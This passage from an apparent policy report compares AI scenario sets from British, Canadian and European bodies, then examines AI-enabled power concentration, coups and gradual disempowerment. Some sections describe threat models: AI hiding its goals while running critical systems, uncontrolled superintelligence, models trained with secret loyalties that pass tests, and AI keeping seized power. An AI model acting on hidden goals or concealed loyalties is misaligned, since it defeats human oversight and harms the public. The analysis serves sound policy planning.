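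| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI of similar ability replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI surpasses experts at nearly everything, hides its own goals and runs critical systems | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These scores come from the full scenario narratives. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn 2 for access.)

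Four of the five scenarios are clearly based on scenarios from the 2023 set. Slow Burn is based on "AI Disappoints", Open Frontier on "AI Wild West", Transformation Economy on "AI Disrupts the Workforce", and Take-Off on "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes moved into Take-Off.

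The scores are not comparable across the two sets. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and its predecessor scored 3, but its AI is not weaker. In 2023 the bottom of the scale was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. Agents had passed that level by 2026, and a system that scores 1 on the new scale writes nearly all software code. The top of the range has also moved. One of the 2023 wildcards was an AI that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at all tasks, which the office thought possible but not likely by 2030. Much of that wildcard is now in Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios.

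The office says it used the same method again, but it describes no second round of elimination and voting. It revised the axes and rewrote the stories. Six axes with five scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios leave out almost all of them. Officials therefore need to know which outcomes always appear together. Only one scenario has the top capability score, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. The set has no scenario in which AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and reliably obeys whoever owns it.

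The office similarly acknowledges that it generally assumed people would use AI more as it became more capable, although restricted access, laws or habits could keep use low. It also warns that shortages of energy and computing power could hold back widespread use in many futures, and that METR's measurements of software tasks provide little direct evidence about messier kinds of work.

Departments can narrow the set further when they adapt it. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed very capable AI because it wanted to know how the health and care system should use and govern it. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two slower scenarios. That selection fits its question, but leaves its plans untested against a slowdown in which many AI start-ups collapse.

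### A Canadian set chosen for neglected dangers

Cass-Beggs and da Mota used a similar grid for the workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran with the Privy Council Office. They had three axes:

- five paths for AI capability, from a stall to exponential growth;
- high or low controllability, meaning whether people can reliably make AI do what they intend;
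- many developers at the frontier, two close rivals, or a single leader.

That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They chose five, concentrating on extreme cases because these are harder for governments to handle and usually get less attention. In "AI Stall", progress stops but AI use spreads. In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls just short of human level and could advance sharply at any time. In "Hypercompetition", rivals control several superintelligent systems, and in "Hyperpower", a single company or government controls one. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence.

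Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out the path that ends at roughly human-level AI in 2030, which removed 6 of the 30 combinations. They expected this stage to be brief because a developer with one such system could run many copies at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. The British office evidently disagreed, since in two of its five scenarios AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and is still at about that level in 2030. If the British view is right, officials who rely on the Canadian set will have only one scenario, Precarious Precipice, to plan with for what could be a long period.

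Three of the five Canadian scenarios each rest on an assumption that their own writers doubt, so the set is not a sample of likely futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall in AI progress "highly unrealistic" and consider human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence arrives soon. They kept the stall to mark the lower limit of what could happen, and controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

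They describe the work as a starting point rather than a comprehensive account. They also list variables they mostly left out, such as the political context, officials' ability to understand AI, and a crisis of information integrity, and invite readers to vary the scenarios accordingly.

### What "incoherent" can mean

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published more of its reasoning about discarded combinations. It began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. One question was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

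The centre tried to keep only factors that did not cause one another. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British office gave job losses their own axis, which makes sense for a government because several ministries would have to deal with them. However, this makes the British axes overlap, so a scenario with very capable and widely used AI will tend to score high for job losses too.

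There were 512 combinations, so the centre's staff compared pairs and groups of three instead of reading each combination in full. They discarded combinations for three quite different reasons.

This step removed one group of answers that seemed contradictory: a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. The first two conflict if the leading developer is American, but both can be true, as the centre defined them, if it is Chinese. The step therefore also removed a future in which China is clearly ahead.

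The centre also thought an arms race between the United States and China was implausible without AI that automates research. Its staff argued that AI would not become such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. The British office's Open Frontier scenario comes close to this combination, because AI progress slows but the United States and China still lead rival blocs, and cyberwarfare between states drives escalation.

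The centre also left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay short. This was reasonable, but officials who do not know about the omission could conclude from the set that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-Off, each with two endings. It describes them along two axes, which are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The axes guide the reader, but the centre did not use them to build the set, since two axes with two outcomes each would produce only four scenarios.

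Reviewers also changed the stories. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of its experts expected a long standoff, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each. The centre says its April 2025 cut-off date, its decision to leave out effects on particular sectors, and the limited range of views among its 20 experts all restrict what the scenarios cover. It chose not to give likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

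Agreement between these sets is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same people worked on them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both the centre's scenarios and the British set of 2026. If all these sets omit the same danger, it may only be because the same group of experts did not think of it.

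### Scenarios without axes

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, which the Canadian government's foresight organisation released in February 2026, has no stated axes. Its staff combined 20 of their earlier findings into four scenarios:

- "AI everywhere all at once", in which sensors and AI systems constantly make decisions about people;
- "Wired for connection", in which people rely on AI companions for friendship, love and advice;
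- "Algorithms in the shadows", in which institutions use unreliable AI and nobody answers for its mistakes;
- "Automation's ripples and riptides", in which AI transforms work and spreads the gains unevenly.

These four scenarios are more like aspects of one future than alternative futures, because a single city could experience all of them. AI is widely used in all four, so officials cannot use them to test how a plan would fare if the public rejected AI. The set also has no grid, so readers cannot see which combinations the writers considered.

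This approach let them write about ordinary life. In one comic strip, a woman with good credit and a steady job applies for 22 apartments and gets an instant rejection each time. A system that landlords share has marked her down for "frequent nightly visitors". The visitor is her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights, but she never learns why she was rejected. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the AI is not especially advanced. A team that started with axes for capability and international cooperation would probably not think of this case, but a housing ministry could use it to check whether tenants have any right to an explanation.

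### The choice of date

Scenario writers also have to decide how far ahead to look. The British office used 2030 both times, so its horizon shrank from seven years to four. The shorter horizon makes the scenarios more useful for current decisions, but slow changes look small over four years. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less often, but the warning that they will probably become "increasingly disempowered" appears only in a short outlook to 2040 at the end. Policy Horizons Canada sets several of its vignettes in 2035, which gives habits and institutions more time to change.

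Fast changes can overtake a scenario before the year it describes. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete programming tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. Frontier systems reached that range on METR's measure by February 2026, less than a year after the Ottawa workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that other users could choose a different year, such as 2027 or 2035, and keep the same grid.

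### Keeping British policy out of the stories

The rule that keeps UK government policy out of the British scenarios is meant to make policies easier to compare. If a scenario already included a ban on the most dangerous models, it would be hard to tell how much licensing AI developers would further reduce cyber attacks. Without that policy in the scenario, officials can compare licensing, a ban and doing nothing from the same starting point.

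Under this rule, the office deliberately included no largely favourable scenario in its first set in 2023, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. The office also admitted that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing". The scenarios therefore describe problems for ministers to solve, and probably make the future look worse than it would be once ministers responded.

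The office found it harder to keep the rule when it added a favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, in 2026. In this scenario, allies including the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Britain belongs, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. AI has also transformed public services, which presumably required some decisions by ministers. An official who used the scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be testing something it already includes.

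The Centre for Future Generations instead let governments act. In one ending of Plateau, criminals get hold of powerful open-weight models, and the United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the publication of any more. Including government responses is more realistic, and it shows governments acting after the models have spread. But to measure the effect of an earlier ban, officials would first have to remove these bans from the story.

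Leaving out British policy also tends to hide the danger that the British state itself could pose. In the 2026 scenarios, hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters and the United States restricts access to the best systems, while Britain mostly loses income and influence. No scenario shows a British government using AI to monitor its opponents or to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. The rule does not strictly exclude such scenarios, since abuse of power is not a policy intervention in the usual sense. But a team that starts by leaving out the government's choices is unlikely to write about its abuses, and civil servants would find it awkward to publish such a story about their own ministers.

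The office's supporting evidence has the same gap. Annex B of the 2026 report divides the six axes into 28 smaller uncertainties. Two cover AI use by consumers and by businesses, but none covers its use by government. Anyone who wanted to test whether Parliament or the courts could stop a minister from misusing AI would have to write a new scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who published through a think tank, included versions of Hyperpower in which the danger is a government or a faction within it, though the governments they name are American and Chinese.

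### Power and information in the British set

The British set uses neither political power nor the information ecosystem as an axis. Both appear in the 28 smaller uncertainties in Annex B, but only as parts of other subjects.

The material on access comes closest to covering political power. In it, the Government Office for Science discusses how few companies lead the market, and whether governments might take control of them through partnerships or nationalisation. This concerns control over AI, which is different from control over elections, courts or armed forces. Because of this difference, an official who used the access score to find the scenario with the most concentrated power would choose the wrong one. Transformation Economy, in which two companies dominate the market, scores 1 for access, while Take-Off scores 2, even though a partnership between the American government and leading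 companies holds "extreme power" in that scenario.

Annex B covers information even less. It mentions disinformation as one kind of malicious use, and lists misinformation and a loss of "ideological pluralism" among harms to society. It does not discuss whether journalists, platforms and public bodies could still establish what is true. The stories go further. In Slow Burn, fabricated media routinely create false accounts of major events, and trust in democratic processes declines. But Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5 for security, so anyone who looked only at the scores would take it for one of the safer futures.

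The office's earlier report helps explain these omissions. In 2023 the Government Office for Science separated critical uncertainties from "more certain" trends, which it assumed would be present to some extent in all five scenarios. These trends included worsening disinformation and continued dominance by a few AI companies. The method requires an axis to be uncertain, so neither trend could be used as one.

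The reasoning is sound about causes, but their consequences are still uncertain enough to be scenario axes. For example, officials can be nearly certain that AI will produce more false content without knowing whether the public will be able to find out who won an election. They can also expect a few companies to stay ahead but not know whether regulators will be able to make them obey the law.

In 2026 the office described its approach as "techno-political" and said that its axes did not explicitly focus on effects on society, which policymakers might wish to develop themselves. Adding an axis with two outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so splitting a single scenario takes less work. A team could write two versions of Slow Burn, one in which broadcasters and election officials can still prove that a video is fake and one in which they cannot, and leave all six scores unchanged.

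## Power concentration as a planning scenario

A team has to decide how much political power is too much before it can write scenarios about who holds it. "Power concentration" can mean a company that controls most of a market, a country far ahead of its rivals, or a faction that takes over a government. Each of these dangers can make the others worse, but a plan that works against one may do nothing about the rest.

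### What others can no longer check

The most important part of the definition of power concentration given earlier is that others can no longer check a small group's decisions. Governments and large companies routinely make decisions for other people, and this is tolerable because someone else can usually stop or reverse them. To do so, a court or parliament must find out about the decision, have the authority to overrule it, and be able to get its ruling carried out. If ministers answer parliament's questions but parliament never learns what their AI systems do, it has lost its check on their decisions even though no law has changed.

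*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines the extreme form more strictly. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition is global in scope. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reserves the term for a world in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, seizing even the most powerful government on Earth would be only a step towards extreme power concentration.

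These definitions suit organisations choosing which global problems to work on but are less useful to a national government. A dictatorship in Canada would fail both tests because it would leave more than 99% of humanity under other governments, yet Canadian officials would presumably still want to prepare for that risk.

A company dominates a market when it controls the supply of something others need. Parts of the AI industry already look like this. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Such companies can raise prices and choose their customers. But governments can still tax, fine or break them up, so market dominance becomes power concentration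 only when governments lose that ability or no longer dare to use it.

One state's dominance over others is different because its own citizens may keep all their rights, including the right to vote their government out, while people in weaker countries have no vote in that state and no court to appeal to. A seizure of power inside a state is a separate case, in which a faction takes over the government or escapes the institutions that restrain it. This can happen in a country with no influence abroad and a competitive AI market. Even if a competition authority kept ten rival developers in business, a president could still misuse all their products.

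### Two hard cases

Suppose a popular government wins a fair election and has sole access to the best AI systems in the world. It has clearly gained power through AI, but its popularity does not show whether others can check it. Planners could ask whether officials would obey a court that ruled against the government, and whether new ministers would control the AI systems from their first day in office if the opposition won the next election. If the answer to both is yes, power is not yet concentrated domestically, though the country may well dominate others.

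Sole access makes those answers less reliable. The government could use the systems to monitor opponents or find ways around a ruling against it, and the people meant to check it would have weaker tools. So planners could reasonably treat this case as an early warning, and settle the rules for handing over the systems while the government still expects to obey them.

A company could sell its AI to everyone at a fair price and still keep most of the resulting wealth. Stead and Hobbs count this as one route to extreme concentration, so wide access to a product does not rule out the danger. The difference between market dominance and power concentration is whether a government can still tax and regulate the company, which may vary by country. An American firm might have to obey the US government but be able to ignore a smaller state whose hospitals and banks would stop working if the firm withdrew.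 This would be market dominance in the United States but much closer to power concentration in the smaller state.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known case for taking a seizure of power seriously. Rulers need many people to cooperate with them, and the checks that prevent coups today depend on people being able to refuse. AI could replace those people. Only a few actors will have access to the strongest systems, and those systems may obey whoever controls them. If all this is true, a group too small to take over a state today could do so with AI.

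Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. A ruler also needs soldiers, prosecutors and tax officials, as well as generals and senior officials who could lead a coup. If AI did all these people's work, the ruler would no longer need to keep them loyal.

Plotters could use AI to help stage a coup without automating an entire army. 80,000 Hours points to several historical coups in which a few battalions succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene. AI could help such a group plan the coup, watch its opponents and run the ministries afterwards. The group would still need some willing soldiers, because AI systems do most of their work on computers and cannot arrest anyone. Even in the British Transformation Economy scenario, robots are still uncommon outside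 industrial settings in 2030. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a coup with no soldiers at all would require armed forces that rely heavily on autonomous weapons.

The claim about narrow access looks doubtful at first in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks. That was five points above the previous best, from OpenAI, or about four months of progress, since the record had been rising by about 14 points a year. Eight days after Anthropic released the model, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

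Open-weight models also spread access. The best ones are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months (about three, in a 2025 estimate used by the Government Office for Science), but the gap may grow. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

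These figures cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. In November 2026, Anthropic published results in cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lead of a few months would also matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. A president plotting to seize power would need an advantage over the people who would resist, such as judges, legislators and local officials, rather than over rival AI companies. Those people may have no frontier model at all. An open-weight model would help them analyse what was happening, but it would not give them control of the army's systems.

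Close competition is therefore good evidence against a coup by a single company in the near future, but much weaker evidence against one by a head of government, who could require all the competitors to cooperate.

Whether AI systems would obey a plotter depends on how developers train them. 80,000 Hours describes several ways a plotter could gain control of them. A government might have military systems trained to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone at a developer might give models a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally in tests but served that person's interests once the state relied on them. A foreign power or domestic faction might hack into many military systems at once.

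Developers can train models to refuse unlawful requests, and a model that refused to help plan a coup would be a useful obstacle. But anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it, and the Government Office for Science notes that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A company can also refuse such requests itself, but only until the government finds a more willing supplier. Anthropic and the US Department of War recently had a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, which Stead and Hobbs regard as a warning of how these risks could develop.

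Another objection is that the AI might not obey the plotters. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, with few people available to control them. If those systems had other aims, they could keep the power for themselves. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it also makes the coup more dangerous for everyone else if someone careless attempts it.

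Court rulings and election results take effect only when people carry them out. A judge who rules against a president relies on marshals, clerks and soldiers to act on the ruling, and an election removes a government only if officials count the votes and hand over the offices. If AI systems did this work and obeyed the president, the law could stop having any effect without being changed. Elections also come at fixed intervals, and 80,000 Hours suggests that very fast AI progress could make them too slow to have much influence.

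Those who trust existing institutions reply that these have survived powerful technologies before, and that judges and voters will see the danger coming. They may be right if automation is gradual and public. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt this would be enough for superintelligence. They argue that even in well-established democracies, existing checks might fail against a faction that controlled both the strongest AI and the armed forces. They propose placing such a system under an international body that includes rival military powers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to take it over. They concede that a small international faction could capture this body too.

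The argument depends on all of its claims being true, so a government can reduce the risk by acting on any of several of them. It could keep people in posts where refusal matters, give courts and legislatures access to strong models, or require tests for hidden loyalties. The claim about dependence on human refusal is the best supported, and a government can act on it without knowing when more capable AI will arrive.

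### Concentrated power in the official scenarios

In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all of the frontier market because nobody else can afford the largest training runs. Open-weight models are around 18 months behind. The US government influences the companies without owning them. Britain depends on their systems for productivity and defence, and its access to the most advanced ones may depend on staying aligned with the United States. The scenario therefore combines market dominance with one state's dominance over others. Nobody seizes power in it, though in the outlook to 2040 the United States could nationalise the companies and restrict access further.

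Take-Off goes further by giving a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies exclusive access to the best systems at first. Britain and other intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. The partnership directs millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about what weapons to buy. But the Government Office for Science concentrates on the danger from the AI's own hidden goals, and does not describe who runs the partnership or whether Congress and the courts can restrain it. Officials who wanted to use the scenario to test for a seizure of power would need to add those details.

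In the Canadian Hyperpower scenario, whoever controls the only superintelligence uses it to hold back all competing projects, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that this gives "effective omnipotence" over everyone without one. This assumption makes the scenario stark but leaves officials little to do once it has begun, so nearly all its lessons concern prevention. The scenario has six versions, in which the controller is the American or Chinese government, an American or Chinese company, some other country or entity, or an international organisation.

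Participants in the Ottawa workshop discussed Hyperpower only with the United States or China in control. In the American version, they expected many customers to have paid access while one company's chief executive kept ultimate control and reserved the most dangerous uses. They saw nuclear conflict as the main risk, because an adversary might attack before the gap became too wide. Several thought the mere belief that someone was close to superintelligence could start a war. They also imagined struggles for control inside the United States, ranging from nationalisation to a military coup.

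In the Chinese version, participants identified no benefits. Some explained the difference by saying that the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be "on their good side" when the Americans developed the system. The discussion exposed a planning assumption that the United States would remain friendly, but it gave officials nothing to prepare.

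Some of the Canadian recommendations also conflict. For Hypercompetition, in which several actors control superintelligent systems, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest bringing AI companies under democratic state control before the companies can take over the government. This would reduce the danger from a chief executive, but it would put the strongest AI and the army under the same leadership, a combination they think established checks might not withstand. Under Hyperpower, they advise favouring whichever organisation could best resist a takeover by a faction. This seems the better rule because it does not assume that the state is always safer.

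A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how power could become concentrated without a coup or a cancelled election. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its own research, and the US government responds by placing all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and analysis. Three years later the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI, but gives up when the council's economic models predict disaster. The president has the authority to object but depends on analysis supplied by Apex.

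### Assumptions and choices

These scenarios cast doubt on several assumptions governments ordinarily make. Each scenario leads to a choice officials would find hard to make quickly.

| Planning assumption | Scenario in which it may fail | Choice it forces |
|---|---|---|
| The country will keep its access to foreign frontier models | Transformation Economy, where access depends partly on political alignment | Which public services to keep running on weaker models that nobody abroad can withdraw |
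| An ally will share its best systems promptly | Take-Off, where allies get limited access months later | What to concede in other policies in return for earlier access |
| A regulator can make a dominant supplier obey | Transformation Economy, where two foreign companies hold nearly all the market | Whether to penalise a company that could cut off its service |
| State control of AI protects the public | Hyperpower, where a faction in government takes control | Whether to nationalise a developer, and who would then oversee it |
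| People will notice and refuse a dangerous instruction | Take-Off, where people approve AI recommendations they barely understand | Which instructions an AI system must refuse, and who decides |

The British scenarios do not fully test the assumption that Britain will keep its access to foreign models. In the evidence behind them, the Government Office for Science lists that access as one condition for the futures with high adoption and heavy job losses. A department could write a variation of the Transformation Economy scenario in which a trade dispute leads the United States to suspend access for a month. Officials would then have to decide whether hospitals or tax offices should get the remaining capacity. They would also find out whether an open-weight model 18 months behind the frontier could do the work.

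Deciding who may check an executive's own use of AI is even harder. A ministry's internal inspectors understand its systems but report to the minister. The company that supplies the model may see how officials use it but has an incentive to protect its contract. A court can demand evidence, but only after someone brings a case, and people rarely sue over a system they don't know about. A parliamentary committee can ask questions at any time, but the governing party often has a majority on it, and few members could interpret a technical log.

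An auditor who reports to parliament might avoid some of these problems. The auditor would need records that ministers could not delete, staff able to examine a model, and a legal right of access that did not depend on the government's consent. Parliament would have to create these powers while they still seemed unnecessary, because a government that has started to abuse its AI systems has no reason to let anyone inspect them.

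### When the organiser is the danger

Most government exercises prepare for something the government wants to prevent, such as a flood or a foreign cyber attack. When the scenario is about an executive abusing its power, the organisation that chooses the scenario, invites the players and keeps the results may also be the one that others need to restrain.

The conflict can affect an exercise even when everyone involved is honest, and it may help explain why no British scenario shows a British government abusing AI. The choice of contributors also matters. Thirteen departments and other government bodies, all part of the executive, contributed to the workshops for the 2026 British scenarios. The outside contributors came from universities, companies and research organisations. The published list includes nobody from Parliament or the judiciary, which would have to act if a minister misused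 AI.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A government can usually justify keeping the results of a security exercise confidential because they would help an attacker. But when the exercise examines how a prime minister could escape parliamentary control, the potential attacker is the prime minister. If the government kept the results secret, only the executive would learn where the checks were weak. Publishing them would also help plotters, but it would at least give judges and legislators a chance to respond.

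### The Brennan Center exercises

One solution is for someone else to run the exercise. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, held five tabletop exercises about an American president with authoritarian aims. The exercises tested the human checks that the argument about AI-enabled coups depends on, though they were not about AI.

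The Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* reports 175 participants, including Republicans, Democrats and independents. Among them were former cabinet members, governors, members of Congress, generals and business executives. There were five six-hour sessions, three in person and two by video, with about 35 people in each. A Red team played the administration, a Blue team opposed it, and other players, such as judges, were nonaligned. The organisers assumed that Donald Trump had won a second term and based the president's aims on Trump's public promises. Everyone who played the president was a Republican or a former Republican.

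In the Brennan Center's *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (2024), Barton Gellman, who co-led the project, described a game in which the president ordered troops into American cities on Inauguration Day to clear protesters. A judge dismissed a legal challenge because the law left the decision to the president. The House of Representatives moved to withhold funding, but the attorney general found another source. One governor tried to keep control of her state's National Guard. To the organisers' surprise, a governor on the president's side also objected, because his Guard members worked as police officers, firefighters and paramedics.

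The country's most senior military officer asked the president to define the mission and say when soldiers could use force. He did not disobey, but the president fired him. Another general warned that the plan would use up about half of the forces set aside for crises abroad, and the president fired that general too. The president eventually dropped the idea of a nationwide call-up, but nothing came close to stopping him from using troops against the demonstrators. There was little bloodshed, largely because of a dice roll that the organisers used to represent chance.

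Almost everything that slowed the president down came from his need for other people. He needed soldiers who had other jobs, and a general to turn "restore law and order" into an order that a unit could carry out. An AI system that could draft such an order would have removed the general's chance to ask questions. Gellman also thought no president could find enough people who were both loyal and experienced to fill the thousands of posts an authoritarian programme would require. That limit is real today, but capable AI systems could weaken it by supplying the experience.

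In two of the other games, the Red team acted on so many fronts at once that its opponents could not keep up. In one of them, prosecutors who resisted bringing false charges resigned or lost their jobs, and the attorney general replaced them. In a game about mass deportations, the Blue team focused mostly on lawsuits that moved too slowly. Nobody had a good answer to the most pressing legal question, which was what to do if the president defied a court order.

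Gellman concluded that an authoritarian president has a "structural advantage" over any lawful effort at restraint. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organisers chose a president who cared little for legal limits and opponents who obeyed them, which partly built the advantage into the game. The practical questions that came up are more informative. People who had held the relevant offices did not know whether city police could stop federal marshals from rounding up people who had no papers with them, or whether a governor could send National Guard troops into a neighbouring state that did not want them.

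Running the exercises outside government made much of this possible. A federal agency could hardly have asked its staff to play against a candidate who might lead them within months, but the Brennan Center could name the president as the danger and publish the results before the election. The participants could draw on long experience without risking their current jobs, although former officials may not know the latest plans or classified legal opinions.

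Independence also meant that the organisers could not change federal rules. Their advice was mostly for governors, lawyers and campaigners. They suggested that state officials study the limits of their authority in advance, and that individuals and organisations commit beforehand to specific lawful actions they would take if a president crossed certain lines. After the November election, Brooks wrote in *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, published in The New Republic, that "we are not nearly ready".

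An outside organiser can also look partisan. The Brennan Center took no position on how people should vote, and some of its staff were planning for a Democratic victory. But all five games concerned one candidate, and *Here’s How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, a participant's article in The New Republic, gave the games' core conclusion as the need to get out the vote for Kamala Harris. This gave Trump supporters an easy reason to dismiss the findings, including those that would apply to any president. Gellman pointed out that Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson, both Democrats, had used the FBI to spy on opponents. Playing the same game with presidents from each party would have made the broader findings harder to dismiss.

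A month into Trump's second term, Galen wrote in *America's Dark Future* that too much of what the players had learned was coming true. Galen had played on the Red team, so this is a participant's opinion rather than an independent check. The organisers had also based the president's plans in the exercise on Trump's own statements, so any resemblance to later events may show only that Trump meant what he said.

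Outside groups could run similar exercises on AI. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, an online essay that quotes the Brennan Center's description of its project, suggests that an existing organisation might run them. A parliament could commission one and have players from several parties take the role of the executive. The organisers would need some help from the government, because outsiders may not know which AI systems the ministries use, what the contracts allow, or who can switch the systems off.

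## Gradual disempowerment as a planning scenario

People could lose control over their government and economy even if nobody tried to take it from them. In gradual disempowerment, ministers, managers and voters hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, usually for good reasons, until people can no longer change the overall result. A coup, by contrast, leaves a small group in charge.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the best-known case for taking this danger seriously in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They do not assume that AI systems plot against people or that AI improves in a sudden jump.

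1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought.
3. AI will offer a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
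4. Once firms and governments need people less, they have less reason to look after them, and votes and purchases lose much of their force.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one tends to spread.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, with no way back.

The argument depends most on the claim that being needed protects people. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". They also expect AI to worsen existing problems. For example, AI systems would be more effective at pursuing the rewards that markets already offer for harmful things, such as addictive products.

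Gradual disempowerment could be absolute or relative. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Officials would find relative disempowerment harder to recognise because the economy would be growing, crime would be low and public services would work well.

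*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent when people also have no realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. By this standard, a ministry that relies heavily on AI is dependent but not yet disempowered if it could still take the work back.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. People therefore do most of the work and decide most of what the economy produces, so a firm that ignores them loses customers and staff.

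If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be the main way money reached households. People would have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could carry on without the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to move in this direction even if their managers would prefer not to. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for human workers, while few similar rules apply to AI. Firms and workers may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to master it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

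Wages might give little warning of gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A finance ministry tracking average earnings would see them rise until quite late.

### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and work in government offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, a government would lose less by neglecting its people.

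The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi and Omani citizens do not, and they better illustrate relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

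Norway is a counterexample. It has large oil revenues but remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. It also still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that resource income does not destroy democracy by itself, and that the institutions a country already has matter a great deal.

Replacing officials with AI would remove their ability to refuse a plotter's orders. It would also remove the judgment of a caseworker who can see that a rule makes no sense for a particular family, and citizens would lose that protection even under well-meaning leaders. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, the law might become too complex for people to follow unaided, and anyone reviewing an AI's decision might need another AI system to explain the decision to them.

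### Culture

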